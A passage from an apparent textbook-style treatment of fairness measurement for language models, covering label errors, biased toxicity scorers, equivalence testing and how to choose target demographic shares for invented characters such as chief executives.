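For the picture game, human dialogues with reliable gender labels and equal weights could be a reasonable goal, because the score concerns words that most people use correctly. A hospital evaluating a program that drafts clinical notes could collect equal numbers of notes about Black and white patients, but a program that imitated those notes perfectly would still cast doubt on Black patients more often.

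## Checking the goal data before they are used

A hospital could try to repair its clinical notes by editing them until they express doubt about Black and white patients equally often. To know when to stop, it would need to know each patient's race, recognize doubting language reliably and have enough notes to tell a real difference from chance. Failing at any of these can make unequal data look equal, or lead an editor to damage data that were already equal. The group labels should be checked first, because every later check compares the groups they define.

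### Group labels

| Source of labels | What it can miss | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | People described without a listed word; other meanings of listed words | Many wrong or missing matches in a sample read by hand |
| Annotators | Mistakes that the annotators share | Agreement barely above chance, or lower for one group |
| Self-report | People who did not answer | More missing answers in one group |
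| Classifier | People who do not fit the patterns it learned | Error rates that differ between groups when compared with self-reports |

*I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), which introduced a large set of identity terms for testing language models, points out that word lists take few resources to use and let an evaluator trace each mistake to a particular word. But published lists contain some surprising entries. The gender list in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) includes "doctor" and "engineer", and its race list includes "white" and "brown", so a sentence about a doctor's white coat would match both. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) uses "straight" as a term for heterosexual people and "broke" for poor people. Lists also leave words out. The 20-entry female list in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) lacks "wife". It also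 has "femen", apparently a misprint, where the male list has "males".

A list of explicit terms will miss people whose identity the text only implies, for example by mentioning that a man fasts during Ramadan. Adding such cues to the list is risky because some may be poor evidence of identity. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark based on implied identity, started with 140 candidate cues, but only 60 passed a check of whether people associated them with the group.

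Annotators can recognize implied identity, but if one group is rare, they can have a high rate of agreement by chance. If two annotators each label 5% of texts at random as being about women, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Evaluators should therefore report agreement beyond chance, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which would be 0 here.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend self-reported labels where possible, but these are often incomplete. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that many institutions never collected them or hold inconsistent records, that some people decline to answer, and that labels may be missing more often for some groups than others.

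Self-reported gender is the right standard for checking pronouns, but it can be the wrong one for studying recruiters, who react to the gender that the name on a résumé suggests. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) therefore recommends choosing a narrow concept, such as "gender as perceived from a résumé", and asking recruiters what they perceive. A classifier that guesses gender from names may mistake a woman called Alex for a man. Dong and Wang argue that guessed labels can still yield valid measurements of disparities between women and men, but they consider the guessing illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They would allow it only where no reasonable alternative exists.

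### How wrong labels blur a gap

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which usually makes them look more alike. Let α be the share of items labelled A = 1 that really belong to A = 0, and β the share of items labelled A = 0 that really belong to A = 1. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

If α and β are both 10%, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.16. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) uses the same factor to set a stricter limit on unfairness when training with unreliable labels. With these error rates, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 0.05 must aim for a measured gap of at most 0.04.

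Labeling errors do more damage when a group is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contexts are about women and a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. It will label about 95 contexts as being about women, and half of those labels will be wrong. The evaluator will then measure a true gap of 0.40 between the groups as about 0.20. If the evaluator uses these labels to make half the data about women, only about a quarter of it will be.

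When mistakes are related to the score, the gap can grow instead. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared self-reported race with race inferred from names and addresses for about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. Using self-reported race, average monthly car-insurance premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but the inferred labels produced a difference of $3.42. Both the inferred labels and the premiums depended on where people live. The same can happen with text if a program infers race from dialect and the toxicity score also depends on dialect.

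An evaluator can detect both problems by getting reliable labels for a random sample of each labelled group and recomputing the gap. In GuessWhat?!, this check would have revealed any photographs of women that were put in the wrong group because players disagreed.

### The scoring program

Correct labels don't help if the scoring program makes different mistakes about different groups. Suppose 10% of the original text about each of two groups is toxic, and a toxicity classifier catches 90% of the toxic text about either group but wrongly flags 5% of the clean text about one group and 15% about the other.

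| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, correctly flagged | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Clean text, wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Toxicity rate reported by the classifier | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| True toxicity if an editor makes both reports 22.5% | 20.6% | 10.0% |

The data satisfied score parity from the start, but the classifier reports a gap of 9 percentage points. An editor who closes this gap by raising the first group's rate has to double the amount of toxic text about that group. The more natural remedy is to reduce the second group's rate to 13.5%, but removing toxic text can't achieve this alone, because the classifier would still flag 15% of the text about the second group if none of it were toxic. The editor would also have to delete harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, perhaps because of their dialect.

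Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that dates from 1978. If r is the reported rate, q₁ the share of toxic text that the program flags and q₀ the share of clean text that it leaves alone, then

true rate = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the second group this is (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, the correct value. In practice, evaluators estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have also judged.

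They have to do this separately for each group. If they use the average false-flag rate of 10% for both groups, the formula gives 4.4% and 15.6%, a gap of 11.3 points, which is larger than the gap without correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparisons between models and advises evaluators to report the difference in judge quality with a confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, it is hard to justify using shared error rates.

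### Measured bias in scoring programs

Unequal false-flag rates are common in real classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes several measurements. In one from 2019, models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. In another, a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Changing the threshold at which a text counts as toxic is unlikely to solve the problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity model wrongly flagged more text in African American English than in Standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

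Language models used as judges have similar faults. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models available in early 2026 on texts with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Eighteen models rated the AAVE version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. For short self-introductions, the models called the AAVE version professional 77 percentage points less often.

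Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and some were in the opposite direction. The models rated people with Black names 3.1 points more hireable on average, but dialect lowered hireability by 30.5 points. An evaluator who tested a judge only by swapping names might conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants.

Törnberg doubts that comparing a judge with a small human-labelled sample would reveal these effects. Scoring pairs of texts with matched content is a more sensitive check, because any average difference in score within the pairs comes from the judge. Running the judge several times cannot replace this check. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which vary between runs, from systematic ones. Repeated runs average out the random errors but do not remove a consistent penalty for dialect.

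Human judgments used for the correction can introduce the same bias. In a 2022 study summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier that agrees with these annotators will appear accurate when scored against their ratings. Evaluators should therefore recruit some annotators who know the dialect, and compare ratings across groups of annotators before averaging them.

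### How many texts are enough

Even with perfect labels and scores, a small sample can show a gap that does not exist or hide one that does. For yes/no scores and independent texts, the standard error of a gap is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' error rates and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of texts. The measured gap falls within about two standard errors of the true one in 95% of samples. If both error rates are 10%, 1,600 texts per group determine the gap to about 2 percentage points either way, and 100 per group to about 8. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many texts. Several texts about the same photograph also carry less information than the same number about different photographs.

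A large dataset can still contain few examples of the comparison of interest. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* that only four of the 3,168 sentences in WinoBias contain the words "nurse" and "physician". They built a replacement with 31,756 items.

Correcting for a faulty scorer adds more uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator in the toxicity example has 1,600 texts per group but estimates the classifier's error rates from only 100 toxic and 100 clean texts in each. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 10 points for the corrected gap. Most of this margin comes from uncertainty in the false-flag rates, so having people check 1,000 clean texts per group instead of 100 would reduce it to less than 5 points.

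### Why finding no gap does not show parity

Many evaluators mistakenly treat the lack of a statistically significant gap as evidence of fairness. Huang and Hooker (2026) explain in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the test starts by assuming there is no gap, so a negative result may only mean that the sample was too small. With 100 texts per group and true error rates of 7.5% and 12.5%, the usual test would miss the 5-point gap almost four times out of five. With 100,000 texts per group, it would detect a 0.3-point gap more than half the time, although few people would care about one that small.

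For an *equivalence test*, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, before looking at the data. The test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The evaluator can declare parity only if the data rule out both possibilities. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this requires two tests but no correction for multiple testing, because at most one of the possibilities can be true. The evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the signed difference and checks that it lies entirely inside the margin, which gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring parity. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting this interval with the margin, so that readers can judge how far the conclusion depends on the margin.

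Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The table shows these verdicts for a margin of 3 points and error rates of around 10%. A result counts as a failure only if its whole interval lies outside the margin.

| Texts per group | Measured difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Pass |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | Insufficient information |
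| 1,600 | 6.0 | 4.3 to 7.7 | Fail |
| 100 | 0.0 | −7.0 to 7.0 | Insufficient information |

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect a gap only in the third row. With 100 texts per group, the data cannot pass even if the measured difference is exactly zero. With 1,600 per group, data with no true gap would still fail about a quarter of the time, so a cautious evaluator should collect more texts.

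An evaluator can use the bound on a model's parity gap to choose the margin. With balanced data, the model's gap is at most the goal's gap plus twice the test divergence. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with an expected test divergence of 0.01, the evaluator must keep the goal's gap to 3 points or less.

### Groups that the categories hide or leave out

Data can pass an equivalence test for race and another for gender and still differ between Black women and everyone else. The evaluator therefore has to compute scores for each combination of race and gender, but small samples make these comparisons noisy. Tomar excludes combinations with fewer than 25 test items, but even with 25, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

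Random variation can easily be mistaken for harm. In Tomar's experiments with US census data, fairness methods that narrowed the gap by race or sex worsened a result for combinations of race and sex in 69.9% of cases. But the same criteria gave 55.0% when comparing two runs of an ordinary classifier that differed only in their random seed. Someone who balances goal data by discarding items at random should likewise repeat the draw several times and report how much the gaps between small groups change.

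With more than two groups, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the results. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists several common methods, which can give quite different figures. If four groups have error rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, the average distance from the mean is 7.5 points, the largest distance from the mean is 15 and the difference between the best and worst groups is 20. The difference between the best and worst groups is the safest choice for goal data, because an average can hide one badly treated group.

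Some people don't fit any of the categories in the data. If annotators must label everyone male or female, they may label a nonbinary person male. "He" is then scored as correct and "they" as a mistake, so an editor who tries to reduce errors will make the text worse. Adding a category helps only if it describes people accurately. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* files "non-binary" under "transgender", although these are different concepts. Dong and Wang conclude that inferred gender is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, even where it works for comparing women with men. Evaluators who can't collect better labels should name the people their data do not cover, because a parity gap of 0 doesn't show whether the model treats those people fairly.

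### A poor measure or a wrong goal

Some objections to goal data remain even with better labels and more text. Jacobs and Wallach borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a *construct*, an idea that nobody can observe directly, and its *operationalization*, the procedure that assigns it a number. Toxicity is a construct, and scoring text with a classifier is one way to operationalize it. A procedure is *reliable* if similar inputs give similar results, and *valid* to the extent that it measures the construct.

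Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, several of which suggest further checks on a scoring program. A list of insults lacks content validity as a measure of toxicity because it misses polite contempt. A classifier that reacts to dialect lacks discriminant validity because it partly measures something other than toxicity. Convergent validity means agreement with other established measures, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement can be misleading if the other measures have the same fault. For example, two toxicity classifiers trained on the same biased annotations will probably agree with each other.

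COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, shows the difference between a poor measure and a wrong goal. It uses a new arrest as evidence of a new crime, which is a poor measure because police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. A separate dispute concerned what it means for the program to be fair. Critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach consider this a dispute about values, presented as one about mathematics.

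To tell a problem with the measure from a problem with the goal, an evaluator can imagine that every label and score is correct. In the toxicity example, the complaint would disappear, so the measure was at fault. But even with a perfect sentiment classifier, the evaluator would still have to decide whether news about two religions ought to be equally positive, which is a question about the goal. The two problems are not always separate, because deciding what counts as toxic also involves values. Still, the distinction helps an evaluator decide whether to fix the measure or reconsider what should be equal.

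### What to publish about the goal data

Other people can judge goal data only if they know how the evaluator made them. The following would let them repeat most of the checks:

- The source of the contexts and texts, every step of editing or rewriting, and the reason why the chosen score should be equal between groups.
- The full word lists or labelling instructions, the share of missing labels, and the estimated labelling errors for each group.
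- The number of texts for each combination of group and subject, as Han and colleagues recommend in their checklist, and the people whom the categories leave out.
- The scoring program's name, version and date of use, its error rates for each group with confidence intervals, and the individual scores. Programs can disappear: according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that toxicity-scoring service will remain active only until December 31, 2026.
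- The average score of each group, the parity gap with its 90% interval, and the margin, with evidence that the evaluator fixed it in advance.
- The method of combining several gaps into one figure, and how much the results change when the evaluator repeats any random step.

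## Choosing the target shares when a prompt names no group

Zheng and colleagues tested six models, and 77% to 100% of the US chief executives each model invented were women. Balanced goal data cannot show whether that share is too high. To judge it, an evaluator must compare it with another distribution, called a *comparator*, and there are at least three for a US chief executive.

| Comparator | Share of women | Excess if a model produces 77% | Excess if a model produces 100% |
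|---|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | 44 points | 67 points |
| US residents | 49.8% | 27 points | 50 points |
| Equal categories | 50.0% | 27 points | 50 points |

By all three comparators, the models produced too many women. Chance does not explain the excess, because even the lowest result, from 30 runs, has a margin of error of only about 15 points. If a model made 40% of its chief executives women, the verdict would depend on the comparator. That share is 7 points too high by the first row and about 10 too low by the other two. An evaluator could also report the 40% without comparing it with anything. Adopting a comparator as a target, meaning the standard the model ought to meet, requires an argument.

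### Why parity criteria cannot choose the target

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 13 established fairness criteria and found that none yields target shares. These criteria apply to decisions about existing people, such as loan applicants, whose groups are known in advance. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the approval rates of men and women, but a request to invent a chief executive involves no applicants to approve or reject. Criteria based on error rates also need a correct answer for each person, and an invented character has none. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, so it needs real people and a way to measure their similarity.

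"Fairness through unawareness" forbids a program from using a person's group as an input. A model that receives no information about gender satisfies this rule automatically, even if every chief executive it invents is a woman.

Demographic parity can give a target if we imagine that the model picks each character from a pool of real people, but the evaluator has to choose the pool. If the model picks the same fraction of the pool's women as of its men, the share of women among its characters will match their share of the pool. The target is 49.8% women if the pool is all US residents and 33.0% if it is current chief executives.

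### Four commitments behind a target

Zheng and colleagues ask evaluators to make four choices in a fixed order. They call them commitments because someone else could reasonably choose differently.

The evaluator first states what the repeated runs distribute and for what use. For Zheng and colleagues, the runs distribute the chance to appear as the holder of a role, not the job itself. Their intended use is ordinary writing about the present-day world, which excludes historical reconstruction, writing for a particular audience and simulation of a workforce.

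*Relative notions of fairness* describes an account of discrimination under which a practice is wrong if it demeans a group, whatever the decision-maker believes. A model that never portrayed a chief executive as Muslim could be criticized on this ground, even though no real person gains or loses a job. The chapter also helps explain why nobody sets a target for left-handed chief executives. Handedness would deserve special concern only if it shut people out of opportunities throughout society, as race and gender have done.

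The evaluator must also say what counts as one observation. Zheng and colleagues count each main character once. The HELM benchmark counts male and female words instead, so a story that uses "he" twenty times has twenty times the influence of a story that uses it once. Counting characters also has a drawback, because stories that don't mention an attribute are left out. If 10 of 30 stories mention religion and all ten characters are Christian, the measured composition is 100% Christian, although the other 20 stories name no religion. Zheng and colleagues therefore report separately how many outputs they could classify.

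The evaluator must next decide whose representation counts by naming a population, defining who belongs to it, and defending its relevance to the stated use. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of the country in the prompt because they take the prompt to ask for someone from that country's social world. They acknowledge that the words "in the United States" do not require this reading. Citizens might be the relevant population for a text about civic life, and speakers of the language for a translated advertisement. For a prompt about a doctor in an impoverished district, the people of that district could also be relevant.

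The evaluator then decides how to divide the weight. Zheng and colleagues give every resident the same weight unless someone can defend a relevant difference between residents. A group's target share is then

members of the group / all residents

This target is the same for every role, including chief executives, nurses and cleaners. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no target if an evaluator rejects equal weights and has no other rule to defend.

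Finally, the target shares need a data source. The figure of 49.8% comes from United Nations population estimates, which record sex, while a story conveys a character's gender. Several of the surveys on sexual orientation cover only adults. The general population figures include children, who cannot run companies. Including them hardly affects the share of women, but it could affect ethnic shares in a country where younger generations are more diverse. When a source is poor, it makes sense to look for better numbers while still basing the targets on residents. Where no adequate source exists, Zheng and colleagues calculate no score.

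### From a divergence to a finding of unfairness

These commitments produce target shares, and the evaluator can measure how far a model is from those shares. The evaluator needs two more premises to call that distance unfair.

One assumption is that, for invented characters, unfairness is the distance between the mix of groups a model produces over many responses and the best-justified target. Someone could reject this and require only that every group appear now and then. Others may care more about portrayal than frequency. A model whose invented chief executives are 49.8% women meets the population target even if it describes the men by their decisions and the women by their clothes.

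The other premise is that the measured distance is close to the one that matters. The evaluator uses a limited number of runs to estimate the model's long-run behaviour, a census to represent the public it describes, and the target under consideration in place of one that would survive every objection. More runs reduce only the sampling error. Zheng and colleagues have not examined every possible target, so they present their results as distances from a target rather than as verdicts on fairness.

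Uncertainty about the target matters less if the serious candidates are close together. By the triangle inequality, replacing a target of 49.8% with 33.0% can change a model's distance from the target by at most 16.8 points, the difference between the two. Zheng and colleagues prove a similar limit for whole distributions. If several targets remain defensible, the evaluator can report the distance from each. A model that produces 90% women is about 40 points above the 49.8% target and 57 points above the 33.0% target, a large excess in both cases.

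### Population shares or workforce shares

Workforce statistics are the obvious alternative to population shares because they describe the role in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues do not dispute their accuracy, but refuse to adopt them by default because being accurate does not make a distribution the right target. The 33.0% results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, among other causes, and the figure does not separate their effects.

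To make this argument, they borrow a model of group differences from *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021). The model has four stages: a person's potential at birth, their developed abilities, the evidence of those abilities, such as a CV, and the decision based on that evidence. Group differences can arise between any two stages. Hertweck and colleagues call the influences between potential and ability *life's bias*. These influences include unequal schools but also personal choices, so life's bias is not always unjust. Who becomes a chief executive depends on a mixture of the influences at all stages.

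Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a more exact way to state the dispute. They ask which benefit or harm a system distributes, which factors are *morally decisive*, meaning that they justify different treatment, and which are *morally arbitrary*. A system is fair if people with the same decisive factors, d, have the same prospects whatever their arbitrary factors, s:

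F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit or harm b, and s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors. For the chief executive prompt, the benefit is being depicted in the role, and gender is arbitrary. The target depends on how much holding the job in real life matters, which cannot be determined from employment statistics. If it is decisive, only current chief executives count, and the target is 33.0%. If it is irrelevant to who may appear in a story, every resident counts, and the target is 49.8%.

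Evaluators often make this choice without noticing. Truong and colleagues found that three widely used measures of stereotyping implicitly treat no factor as decisive, even though a factor such as occupation may justify a difference in tone.

History also affects population shares, through borders, migration and the design of the census. Zheng and colleagues accept this but argue that living in the United States does not depend on having become a chief executive, so barriers to the job do not affect the target shares.

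Population shares work less well as a target for some roles, such as burglars. About half of all invented burglars would have to be women, although most real burglars are men. While a group may benefit when its members are shown as chief executives, being shown as burglars is a burden, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to share that equally. Arrest records are no better as a target, because they would reproduce any bias in policing. The argument for population shares is most convincing for roles that people respect or at least regard as ordinary.

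Workforce shares are the better target when readers will take the output as information. If a teacher asks for 20 typical chief executives to illustrate the labour market, or a company generates imaginary employees to simulate its industry, making half the chief executives women would hide the inequality the reader may want to know about. Zheng and colleagues allow workforce shares for such uses if the evaluator states and defends the aim of matching the workforce.

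A novelist and a teacher can use the same short prompt, and the model may not know which of them is asking. For a prompt that requests only a character, population shares seem the better default, because a single invented person isn't a claim about the labour market. The evaluator should announce the intended use before seeing the results. An evaluator could still pick a convenient use, as Zheng and colleagues admit, but publishing the choice lets others contest it.

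### Equal weight for people or for categories

The population target gives equal weight to each person, while HELM's uniform reference gives equal weight to each category. The two targets are almost the same for men and women in the United States (49.8% and 50.0%), but they differ greatly when groups vary in size. The table shows a country of 100 people, with 90 in a large group and ten in a small one.

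| Rule | Large group's share | Small group's share | Weight of each person in the large group | Weight of each person in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal people | 90% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Equal categories | 50% | 50% | 0.56% | 5% |
| Equal categories, small group split in two | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.37% | 6.67% |

When each group receives an equal share of the characters, each member of the small group has nine times the weight of a member of the large one. If a statistician divides the small group into two groups of five, the ratio rises to 18, and the same ten people receive two thirds of the characters instead of half, although only their classification has changed. Under equal weight per person, they receive 10% in both cases.

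Official categories differ between countries, so giving every category an equal share would produce different targets. The Canadian classification that Zheng and colleagues use has 13 categories, seven of them Asian, while the one for England and Wales has five, one of them Asian. Equal shares would make 54% of invented Canadians Asian, but only 20% of invented people in England and Wales. In the United States, the census has eight categories, the largest with 57.8% of the population and the smallest, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, with 0.19%. With equal shares, a member of the smallest category would have about 300 times the weight of a member of the largest.

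*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proves that a program that reconstructs images from incomplete data may be unable to meet the same fairness requirement under both broad and fine groupings. Suppose the program places Asian and white people in the correct group equally often. If it sometimes confuses South Asians with East Asians, it cannot also have equal success rates when those are separate groups, because each confusion then counts as an error. This lowers the success rate for Asian people but not for white people. A program that samples each possible reconstruction according to its probability keeps the groups in proportion under any grouping.

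Equal shares are still useful because they require no census and prevent small groups from disappearing. With a model that matches the population perfectly, a set of 30 runs has about a 55% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If a developer wants invented patients to test whether a medical program works for every ethnic group, equal numbers are sensible for the same reason that balanced goal data are. The developer is then choosing how carefully to test each group, not how often its members should appear in stories.

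As a compromise, an evaluator could set a minimum share, such as requiring every group to make up at least 5% of the characters. The evaluator would then have to decide which groups qualify, justify the 5% figure, and choose which other groups' shares to reduce when a group is raised from 2% to 5%. This rule also depends on the categories, because splitting a group would add another minimum to meet.

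### Does an unjust history justify parity?

Many people would defend the 49.8% target by pointing out that women have faced unjust barriers to becoming chief executives. Hertweck and colleagues examined this kind of reasoning for decisions about real people. They describe two counterexamples to what they suggest is the natural rule, which is to require equal selection rates if, and only if, the groups have the same potential at birth and the later differences come from unjust conditions or faulty measurement.

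In one thought experiment, children of two groups are equally likely by nature to develop a painful, life-shortening disorder. Discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, which makes the disorder more common among their children. A treatment before birth cures it but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The difference in how common the disorder is between the groups is plainly unjust, but nobody has a reason to want equal treatment rates, because they would mean treating healthy children or leaving sick ones untreated.

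The other case concerns rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in scattered suburbs, because of harmless preferences rather than injustice. Sending the drones where they save the most lives might make city residents ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness requires more equal chances here, although saving more lives also matters. They acknowledge that this example is less conclusive than the other, because someone who cares only about the number of lives saved will disagree.

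An unjust history is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to justify parity, and evaluators also have to consider what is being distributed and who could complain. Zheng and colleagues draw the same lesson for target shares, but only as an analogy, because their characters are not real people. This difference weakens the objection to parity, since enforcing equal rates in the disorder case harms an actual child, while an invented female chief executive takes no real person's job. The remaining complaint would come from readers misled by the characters about the real world.

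### Unequal harms at equal distances

A score that measures only distance from the population target treats a model that makes 10% of its chief executives women the same as one that makes 90% of them women, because both are about 40 points away. But the first model repeats an exclusion that women have suffered, while the second is lopsided without adding to any comparable exclusion of men from the role.

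Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to fairness metrics on similar grounds. They argue that most metrics describe a perfectly fair world and treat any departure from it as injustice, whatever its cause. As an example, they compare two disparities in US higher education: East Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. Under demographic parity, both disparities are violations to be corrected in the same way.

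Reducing a disparity can also make matters worse. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a program, trained on graduate admissions in computer science, that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It did so by favouring subfields with many women, such as human-computer interaction, and it penalized women who applied in fields dominated by men, such as machine learning. A language model could similarly make half of its characters women by making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, which would get the overall share right but keep the stereotype.

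Fazelpour and Lipton add that comparisons between groups miss wrongs that everyone suffers, as when a judge denies parole to all defendants without reading their cases.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that fairness concerns deviation from a theory of justice, and that metrics do not test whether the theory is fulfilled. On this view, an evaluator has to justify the target first and can then use a metric to measure deviation from it. Fazelpour and Lipton would still want to know what caused the deviation and who is responsible for correcting it. They accept metrics as a way to find disparities worth investigating, and they treat ideals as hypotheses about what would solve an actual problem.

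A developer could choose target shares by starting with a complaint. Suppose parents object that a reading app shows their daughters no female engineers. The developer could adopt the population target, check whether the girls' view of engineering changes, and revise the target if it doesn't. This check matters because a score alone wouldn't show that the target needs revising.

### Corrective targets

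If the problem is past exclusion, matching the population may not be enough. A *corrective target* deliberately gives some groups more than their population share. In one simple version, which Zheng and colleagues set out but do not adopt, each group a has a population share P(a) and a weight ω(a), and its target share is

ω(a) P(a) / Σ ω(b) P(b)

where the sum runs over all groups b. With two groups of 10% and 90%, tripling the weight of the smaller one gives it 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of the characters, not 30%. To reach 30%, the weight would have to be about 3.9.

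The formula does not determine the weights. Someone has to decide which groups to adjust, in which direction and by how much, and how to divide what is left among the others. They may base these decisions on evidence of harm, people's rights or consultation with those affected. Giving every small group extra weight would be a poor shortcut, because a small group may be privileged and a large one excluded.

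The 77% to 100% shares of women among chief executives could reflect a deliberate correction of this kind, a general tuning of the models towards diversity or an accident, and the shares alone cannot show which. A corrective target can justify such a result only if someone specifies and defends the target independently of the result. Otherwise, developers could excuse almost any excess afterwards as a correction.

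### Letting users choose

The person who writes the prompt often knows its purpose better than the developer does, which is a good reason to let that person choose the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that gives users of image generators this choice. A user who asks for a doctor can request equal shares, shares based on statistics or shares they set themselves. A language model then looks up any statistics it needs, reports its sources and its confidence, and rewrites the request into versions that each name a group. The system runs each version in proportion to the target. If the target for a group is 20%, 20 of 100 images come from the prompt that names it.

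With p the observed shares and q the target shares, the error is

Σ (p − q)²

If the target is equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, a set of images with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% has an error of about 0.21. Nizam and Davis tested the system on 36 prompts and four image models. Before the intervention, more than two thirds of the images of doctors and chief executives showed people with light skin. Choosing a target moved the results in the intended direction.

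Their contribution is to make the choice of target visible, and they do not claim to identify the correct target or to prevent users from choosing a biased one. The system must still choose for users who express no preference. The experiments used worldwide statistics where available, and otherwise equal shares of six skin types. For "a doctor", a user who selects the United States may receive the shares among working doctors, but may have expected those of the general population. Zheng and colleagues would accept such a workforce target only with a separate defence.

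The system also describes people by race in its prompts but measures skin tone in the images, because race cannot be read reliably from a face. Race and skin tone do not correspond exactly, so Nizam and Davis calculate the error only for targets defined by skin tone.

### Reporting shares without a target

An evaluator who finds no target convincing can still describe the output. Useful summaries include the share of each group, the number of groups that appear, and the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the characters are spread over the groups. But an evaluator who treats higher entropy as better is implicitly using equal shares as the target. For two groups, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when each has half the characters, while a model that matches a population of 90% and 10% reaches only 0.47 bits.

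Some results are informative even before evaluators choose a target. If all 30 chief executives from one model are women, that is hard to reconcile with any target that includes a substantial share of men. A model that matched a target of just 10% men would produce no men in 30 runs only about 4% of the time. Evaluators who disagree about whether the target should be 33.0% or 49.8% can therefore agree that this model has an extreme default. They need a target only to say how large a correction the model needs or to judge less extreme results.

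### When the request already fixes the answer

Before applying any target, the evaluator has to check that the prompt leaves the attribute open. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after users got pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

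The developers mistakenly applied tuning that suited an open request, such as one for a doctor or a teacher today, to a request about a particular time and army. Better target shares would not have prevented the result, because equal shares, shares matching Germany's present population and corrective shares would all have put people in those uniforms who hardly ever wore them.

A prompt can also fix an attribute without giving a date. A request for a nun determines both gender and religion, so the country's residents are the wrong population for those two attributes, though they may still be relevant to ethnicity. Other requests only partly determine an attribute. Most nurses in London in 1900 were women, but not all, so a historical novelist would want shares close to those of the workforce at the time. A director casting a play about the same nurses might deliberately ignore those shares.

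If an informed reader could call a single output wrong, such as one that describes a nun as a man, the evaluator should score each text against the correct answer and use target shares only for the attributes that the prompt leaves open.

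## How the choice of target changes the result

An evaluator can find out how much the choice of target matters by scoring the same outputs against two targets. Zheng and colleagues did this with AP-Bench, a benchmark built on their four commitments. It contains 51,840 short stories and character descriptions written by six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each character has one of six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive or cleaner) in one of twelve places, including the United States and Indonesia.

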